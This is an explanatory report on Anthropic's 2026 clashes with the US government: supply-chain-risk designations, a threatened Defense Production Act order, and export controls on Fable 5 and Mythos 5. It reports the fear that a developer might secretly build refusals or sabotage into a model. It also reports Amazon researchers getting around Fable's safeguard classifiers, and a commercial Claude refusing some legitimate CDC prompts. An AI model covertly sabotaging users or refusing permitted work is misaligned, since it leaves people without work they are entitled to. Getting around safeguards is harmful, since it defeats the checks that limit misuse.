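Michael thought Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. In a court declaration, he recalled its leaders telling him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also reported that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

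Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on government orders to industry, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits, though whether the law allows that is unsettled.

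The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to buy from and essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

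This ban on all commercial activity went much further than ending a contract. Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least a tenth of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and both supply the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have cut Anthropic off from its largest corporate shareholders and from cloud computing it needs to run its business.

Civilian agencies began complying within hours. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. On March 4 the company received two letters from Hegseth, dated the day before, that designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of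 Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two statutes and two courts

In 2010, Congress passed what became 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it was concerned that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. In 2018, it passed 41 U.S.C. § 4713 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which also covers civilian agencies.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
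| Risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology |
| Whom it binds | Suppliers and subcontractors for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons | Suppliers and subcontractors for a wider range of the agency's technology |
| What the official must do first | Consult, find in writing that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, and notify Congress | Make similar findings, and give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
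| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Neither designation binds other agencies or stops two private companies from doing unrelated business with each other. The 2018 act has a separate procedure for exclusion orders that can cover many agencies, but by April the government had not issued one against Anthropic, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

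Anthropic could contest the § 4713 designation only in the D.C. Circuit. Congress set no such limit for § 3252, so the company challenged the designation under that section in a district court in San Francisco, along with the two social media orders. It filed both cases on March 9.

### The spring rulings

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the two social media orders and the § 3252 designation. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for its speech, given it no fair chance to respond and misused the statute. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

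The government's lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's post. According to Wiley Connect, they told Lin that the § 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on Pentagon work. Defense contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called it "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military gets vital AI during an armed conflict.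 They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and sped up the case because Anthropic's challenge was substantial.

At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The third judge was Karen LeCraft Henderson. The court then asked for more briefs, and in June it added Anthropic's second petition to the case.

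### The California judgment

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, after the government filed its full reasons. These were essentially a four-page memo from Michael dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't, and the government offered no evidence in reply.

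The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude. Lin responded in the order that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests each one first. The lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was the Pentagon's distrust of the company, which Michael, in his memo, attributed largely to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

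To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and that the action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, because the Pentagon had cleared and praised the company for two years while the limits were in place. She found no sign in the record that anyone had worried about sabotage before the disagreement became public.

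Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that the government had gone beyond that role, because a customer can drop a supplier but can't normally order other companies to boycott it.

She also ruled that the government should have told Anthropic about its concerns and let it respond before shutting it out of federal work. Anthropic could then have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law requires notices to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but Hegseth's did not. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

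Anthropic lost on its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and on some claims over agencies that had taken no final action. But Lin refused to delay a permanent injunction. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Her ruling did not cover the § 4713 designation, which the Pentagon said in September still stood.

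### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department feared that Claude would then fail to do national security work that it considered necessary and allowed under the contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for treating this as a risk covered by the 2018 act. It held that Hegseth had stayed within the act and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility.

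The two courts may have differed partly because of the wording of the statutes, since it is easier to call an American supplier "any person" than "an adversary." But both courts also considered much the same fear, that a company which openly refuses two uses might secretly build the refusal into its next model. Lin saw no reason to infer future sabotage from an open refusal. Katsas and Rao thought the inference reasonable enough for a decision Congress had left to the secretary. The judges disagreed largely about how much evidence to require when an official makes a prediction about national security.

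On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast.

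The Pentagon may therefore keep excluding Anthropic for now, while Lin's judgment protects the company's business with other agencies and its private customers.

### Who should set the limits

The government can add a practical argument to the democratic case for letting elected leaders set the limits. Armed forces must know in advance what their tools will do, and an officer under missile attack can't wait while a company considers an exception to its terms. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

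The fear of hidden limits also has some basis. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training, and it told Lin's court that giving up the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values." A buyer could reasonably wonder whether the company would train those values into its next model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody found malice, but the episode showed that training can accidentally interfere with legitimate government work. Tests might miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. Hart and colleagues' point about generals applies here too, since a state that suspects disloyalty does not want to wait for proof.

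Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and it claims the same freedom to decide what it sells. It also had technical reasons for limiting how its model could be used, because a developer knows more than a buyer about where the model fails. According to Amodei, the company had never objected to a particular military operation. In the company's view, a supplier's right to refuse means little if the government can label it a security risk for refusing and for explaining why in public.

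Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may decline to buy a model with limits it dislikes, and the argument about command is a good reason to do so. It is a weaker reason for the designation, because the Pentagon could have ended its own contract and accepted Amodei's offer of help with the transition. The government's best reply is that other companies build Claude into products they sell to the military. Lin noted that Michael never raised this problem in his memo and that the ordinary rules for barring a contractor also cover many subcontracts. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so the Pentagon may have needed more than those rules.

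That could justify keeping Claude out of military systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit allowed. It does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor should have to stop buying it for unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorized the boycott.

### What exclusion achieved

Excluding Anthropic did not get the Pentagon its original demand, Claude without the two limits, or give the state any say over how Anthropic trains or releases its models. The Pentagon got the right to decide permitted use by turning to other companies' models, which is a good substitute only if those models are good enough. Its May deals with eight suppliers gave it far more choice.

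Excluding a company puts pressure on it mainly because other customers might leave too. The Pentagon's contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but Anthropic estimated that if the government enforced all its measures, the company would lose 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in total in 2026. Anthropic had a legal interest in showing great harm, so the estimate may be high. But more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

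The government pointed out that Anthropic kept growing that spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was in force at the time. The full measures applied for only about a month, which is too short to show whether they would have forced Anthropic to give in.

Much of the government continued to use Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, restored Anthropic's models on April 3. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the Pentagon's own National Security Agency began deploying Mythos later that month. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

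The Pentagon had not finished moving its classified work to other models when the 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products ended in early September. It is less clear whether the department has ended its contracts with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that it had, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, though they may have meant contracts with other agencies.

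Anthropic argued that the Pentagon didn't really fear sabotage, since it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the phase-out. But a sudden removal could also have been dangerous, so the delay doesn't prove bad faith. The phase-out also shows that a government that relies on a model can't exclude the supplier quickly without harming its own work.

The technology trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If a company decided that keeping two versions of its software, one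 with Claude and one without, wasn't worth the effort, Anthropic would lose business that the government had no power to forbid.

An AI developer negotiating with the Pentagon now knows that public criticism can count against it. A private question can too, since Michael's memo listed the executive's remark about a military operation among the reasons for the designation. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professionals from debating the technology's risks. Discouraging that debate could also hurt the military, because a developer's employees may be the first to notice that a model isn't suited to a task.

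## The Defense Production Act as a means of direction

In his February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to obtain Claude without the company's two limits. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials spoke of using the software even if Anthropic didn't agree. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday. No court has therefore had to decide how far the Act's powers over an AI company extend.

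### What the Act contains

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles are still in use, as Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

Title I lets the president require a company to accept an order and fill it before its other work. The president can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities," which means deciding who gets a scarce good or what a plant may use its capacity for. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies. Allocation is rare, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

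Title III lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, promise to buy their output and install equipment in their factories. In recent deals, the government has also taken shares. The president must normally first determine that industry won't meet the need in time without help. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $30.4 billion for the Act, compared with at least $13.1 billion that Congress had provided since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III doesn't compel companies to do anything, but a company that wants this support may have to accept conditions.

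Title VII lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. It also lets competitors work together under government-approved voluntary agreements, which give them a defense against antitrust claims. Before officials can negotiate an agreement, the president must find that conditions may threaten national defense. Trump made such a finding about limited production capacity and supply chains in a memorandum of June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. AI developers could use such an agreement to share details of attacks on their models.

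Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure. The Biden administration used Title I during a shortage of infant formula in 2022. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Advanced AI fits the definition more easily than infant formula, so a company would have trouble arguing that its industry falls outside the Act.

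### The steel seizure case

Title II of the original Act let the president requisition property. Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court had sharply limited the president's power to seize property without a statute.

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Title II of the Defense Production Act and one other statute allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. It had found Title II's procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. In 1947 Congress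 had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes.

Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he is doing, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. A president who sent officials to take over an AI company's data centers without a statute authorizing it would be in roughly Truman's position. Congress's decision to let the requisition power expire would also count against him.

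The president still has one seizure power outside the Act. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. Congress wrote the section with factories and mines in mind, and it is doubtful that a court would treat an AI model as one of the "articles or materials" it covers.

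### How a rated order works

Suppose the Air Force needs 200 servers for a command center. Its contracting officer writes a normal purchase order and adds a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. The rating is usually DO, but a few programs of the highest urgency get DX, which takes precedence.

The server maker has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, or 10 for a DX order. It must accept unless an exception in the Commerce Department's rules (15 CFR 700.13) applies. If it can't deliver on the date requested, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may turn away a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale or payment. It may also refuse to supply something it doesn't sell, or something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold to anyone for two years. The department can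 override these optional grounds for refusal, which come from regulations. The Act itself is broader and lets the President compel "any person he finds to be capable" of doing the work.

Once the company accepts, it must delay unrated orders if that is the only way to deliver on time. It may not charge the Air Force more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. It must also put the rating on its own orders for parts, so the chip maker must give them priority.

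A company that willfully breaks the rules commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance. The Interior Department issued similar rules for energy in December 2026, which require companies to accept priority orders, with some exceptions, and carry criminal penalties, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

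The Act protects a supplier from liability for damages that result from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. When Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas in the 1970s for delivering jets late, a federal appeals court held that the Act excused delays caused by prioritizing military production for the Vietnam War, even when officials had requested that priority informally. But the Act doesn't guarantee that the government will cover a supplier's losses. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory orders settled with veterans who said it had made them ill, and in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse the companies. An AI developer forced to supply a model for a use it thought unsafe could face the same risk.

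The best-known order of the pandemic went to General Motors. On March 27, 2020, Trump directed the Department of Health and Human Services to require the company to accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. In April the department signed a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, which the company completed around the end of August. General Motors might have had grounds to refuse, because it had never sold ventilators, but it had already started preparing to build them with Ventec, a small manufacturer. Trump's order mainly sped up work the company was willing to do and settled its terms, so it is weak evidence of what the Act can get from a company that refuses.

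### The reporting duty of 2024

The government has used the Act directly on frontier AI developers only to get information. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI relied on Title VII to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and what testers had found when they tried to make a model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

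The duty took effect in late January 2024. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and the duty ended with it.

Critics objected that Congress had meant the information power for studying whether industry could meet defense needs, and that Biden was using it to regulate the safety of commercial products. Nobody tested this objection in court. The government's case had some merit, because officials can hardly judge whether the country has the AI it needs for defense without knowing what companies are building. The order also didn't let officials block a model, even if the reports were alarming. It mainly made the government less dependent on what developers chose to tell it.

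### Five things the government might demand

The February threat was much more ambitious. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the law this way would be unprecedented. How a court would rule depends on exactly what the government ordered. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the main legal analysis, also starts from that point. The table gives rough estimates for five possible demands and the decision right each would shift toward the state.

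| Demand | Decision right affected | Government's chances in court |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to a model on sale | Release | Good |
| The same model without the company's limits | Permitted use | Uncertain |
| A retrained model | Training | Poor |
| The model weights | Custody | Fair for a model the company already installs for customers, poor for one it keeps to itself |
| Computing power | Custody, and in practice halting | Good for rented cloud capacity, less certain for a developer's own machines |

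Priority access is the easy case, because AI companies already sell access to their models. If a developer ran short of computing power, a rated order would require it to serve the Pentagon first. Commercial customers would get slower service and could not collect damages for it.

The second demand is closest to what Hegseth wanted. Because the two limits on Claude were contractual, the government could argue that it was ordering the same product Anthropic already supplied. If a supplier could attach any conditions to a rated order, the power to require acceptance would have little effect. Anthropic could reply that it had never sold Claude without the two limits, so they are part of its regular terms of sale. On this view, an unrestricted Claude is a new product, and Rozenshtein notes that the Act doesn't clearly let the government order one.

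Both readings are plausible, and he concludes that the law's ambiguities help each side. Anthropic weakened its argument by negotiating looser terms for the military than for other customers, which makes its terms look less fixed. The Commerce Department could also override the exception for regular terms. Anthropic would then have to argue that the Act itself doesn't allow this, which is harder than relying on the regulation.

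An order to retrain Claude would go further than one to remove two contract clauses. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), attorneys at the law firm Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture, which fits retraining better than removing the clauses. They called it "likely the most expansive act of government AI regulation" in American history. The Act's wording gives the government some support, since its definition of "services" includes work needed to develop a critical technology item, but a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein also points to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they let the executive decide matters of vast economic or political importance. The government could answer that the Supreme Court has been slow to apply the doctrine to national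 security, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh observed in 2025.

Retraining would be difficult to enforce even if it were legal. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so officials could order Anthropic to do the work but not order any particular researcher to stay and do it. A judge could check whether a company had delivered 30,000 ventilators by counting them, but would have much more trouble telling whether a retrained model performed badly because the task was hard or because the people doing it hadn't tried.

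Whether the Act would support an order for model weights would depend on the model. Anthropic had already delivered copies that it could not alter or shut down, so an order for another copy on similar terms would resemble an ordinary sale. An order for the weights of a model that the company uses only internally would conflict with the exception for goods that a supplier makes for itself. If the Pentagon also wanted to own the weights outright and use them without restriction, the order would start to resemble the requisition power that Congress let expire. The government would probably argue that weights are "technical information," which the Act's definition of materials includes when it is ancillary to using a product. But weights make up most of a model, so they are hardly ancillary to it.

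The government's strongest power under the Act is probably over computing. Cloud companies sell computing to any customer, so they would have little excuse for refusing a rated order for it. The government could use such orders to take capacity that an AI developer had been counting on, delaying a training run without giving the developer an order. It could also try to allocate the developer's own machines, because the Act lists facilities among the things the government can allocate. Rozenshtein notes that courts have hardly tested the allocation power. The Commerce Department's rules reserve that power for shortages that priority orders can't solve, and don't let the government take a disproportionate share of one company's civilian business. An allocation order aimed at a single developer during a contract dispute would be hard to justify under those rules.

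### Whether retraining is compelled speech

Under the First Amendment, the government generally can't make people express a message they reject. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) applies this principle to Claude without endorsing the ruling. Anthropic trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a long document about values and character written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell. If the document and the character it produces are Anthropic's expression, an order to train Claude in different values would make the company express something it doesn't believe.

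A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Does the First Amendment Protect Anthropic From Hegseth*, makes a similar argument based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. Safeguards against surveillance or autonomous weapons might count as the same kind of choice. FIRE, a group that defends free speech, told Reason (2026) that the government's conduct raised concerns including "threats of compelled speech."

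The opposing argument is that Anthropic was refusing to do something, and a refusal isn't automatically speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) makes this point about conduct meant to avoid complicity in another's acts, but still finds evidence of punishment for speech in Trump's and Hegseth's insults about the company's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could require universities to give military recruiters equal access or lose federal funds, because hosting recruiters didn't make law schools endorse them. An order to drop two contract clauses looks more like that case than like the web designer's, because Anthropic could still say publicly that it opposed both uses.

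Retraining is closer to compelled speech, but much depends on the behavior being changed. A model that discusses the ethics of war with soldiers produces something like expression. One that identifies vehicles in satellite pictures is more like a tool, and its developer would have trouble explaining what message a change in its settings conveyed. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform's choices would still be protected expression if its owners left them to an AI tool.

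In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone with outside help and withdrew its request before the courts settled the question. Judge Lin's August 2026 judgment for Anthropic didn't settle it either, because it concerned retaliation for public statements.

### An Act close to expiring

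Most of the Act's provisions expire unless Congress renews them. These provisions lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived them in November during a dispute over the federal budget. The annual defense law then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

As that date approached, Congress passed another short extension, to December 11, 2026, in Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the president signed it on September 2. The Act was therefore still in force in early December, with less than a week left to run. Meanwhile, the administration had kept using it, including for a plan to increase fuel production, according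 to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. The power to demand information also expires, so a president couldn't revive Biden's reporting requirement on the same legal basis until Congress renewed the Act. The protection from liability and the provision for voluntary agreements remain in force.

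H.R. 7688, the House bill to rewrite the Act, would extend it to September 2031 and limit Title I to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service reported that the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate as of mid-August. The bill would limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

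Under this bill, the Pentagon couldn't issue a rated order to an AI company merely because the two disagreed about contract terms. But presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority, and dozens are in force at any time. A president who wanted to compel an AI company could declare another, though he would then have to defend in court the claim that the order addressed that emergency.

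The February threat may also have made renewal harder. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, so it is unlikely to end permanently. But the military relies on it for everyday supplies, and each short extension gives members of Congress who dislike how a president has used it another chance to demand limits.

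## The export-control order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

Export-control law lets the government forbid a transfer until it grants a license, whereas the Defense Production Act lets it make a company supply something. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control power on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide within hours, and the controls lasted 18 days.

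### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

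The government knew the release was coming, according to two accounts from Anthropic's side. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told officials about it several times and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

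Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that officials had already begun to distrust Anthropic over Glasswing's growing membership. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, these included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic had even released Fable.

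### The shutdown

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies contacted officials by Friday morning, according to Axios.

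On Friday, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the weakness or withdraw the models. The company argued that the finding was minor. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick mentioned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but didn't explain how. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. A willful violation of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

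A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that got its last reply from Fable at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and an error message about a minute later.

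### Did Anthropic refuse to fix a dangerous model?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead AI official, gave the administration's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic gave conflicting details in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

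| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to act, and it refused | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, with no details; it never refused to fix anything |
| The danger | The bypass opened up Mythos's hacking abilities | The bypass exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find |
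| The response | The company brushed off the concerns and said Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

The published evidence on the danger mostly supports Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one vulnerability. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But Anthropic ran the comparison and had given Moussouris the report, and the government has published no technical findings.

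Officials may also have worried about what someone would find next. One told Axios that no other model exceeded the bar set by Mythos. The bypass may have been minor, and the model behind the safeguards may nonetheless have been more dangerous than its competitors. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards of such a model has more reason to look for a bigger one. This would justify urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw the model before testing is done.

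Accounts of who refused what conflict and come mostly from anonymous sources, but both sides could be describing the same conversation. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to block the technique, which it could hardly have done within the 90-minute deadline. The demand to fix or withdraw the model in that time was therefore in practice a demand to withdraw it, and Anthropic could have declined while sincerely offering to work on a fix.

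### Amazon's position

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also supplies Anthropic with computing power. Amazon may have reported a product in which it had a stake because it was genuinely alarmed, but some analysts were more cynical about its motives (Fortune, 2026). A simple financial motive seems unlikely, since a shutdown threatened the value of Amazon's investment. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models, and it is unclear whether he expected an order against Anthropic alone.

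Even so, the government was relying on a company with several commercial interests in the outcome. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), denied this at a House hearing in July, saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments come from Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, so CAISI had time for little new testing. Officials might have relied on earlier tests or on the National Security Agency's existing concerns.

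### The conditions of return

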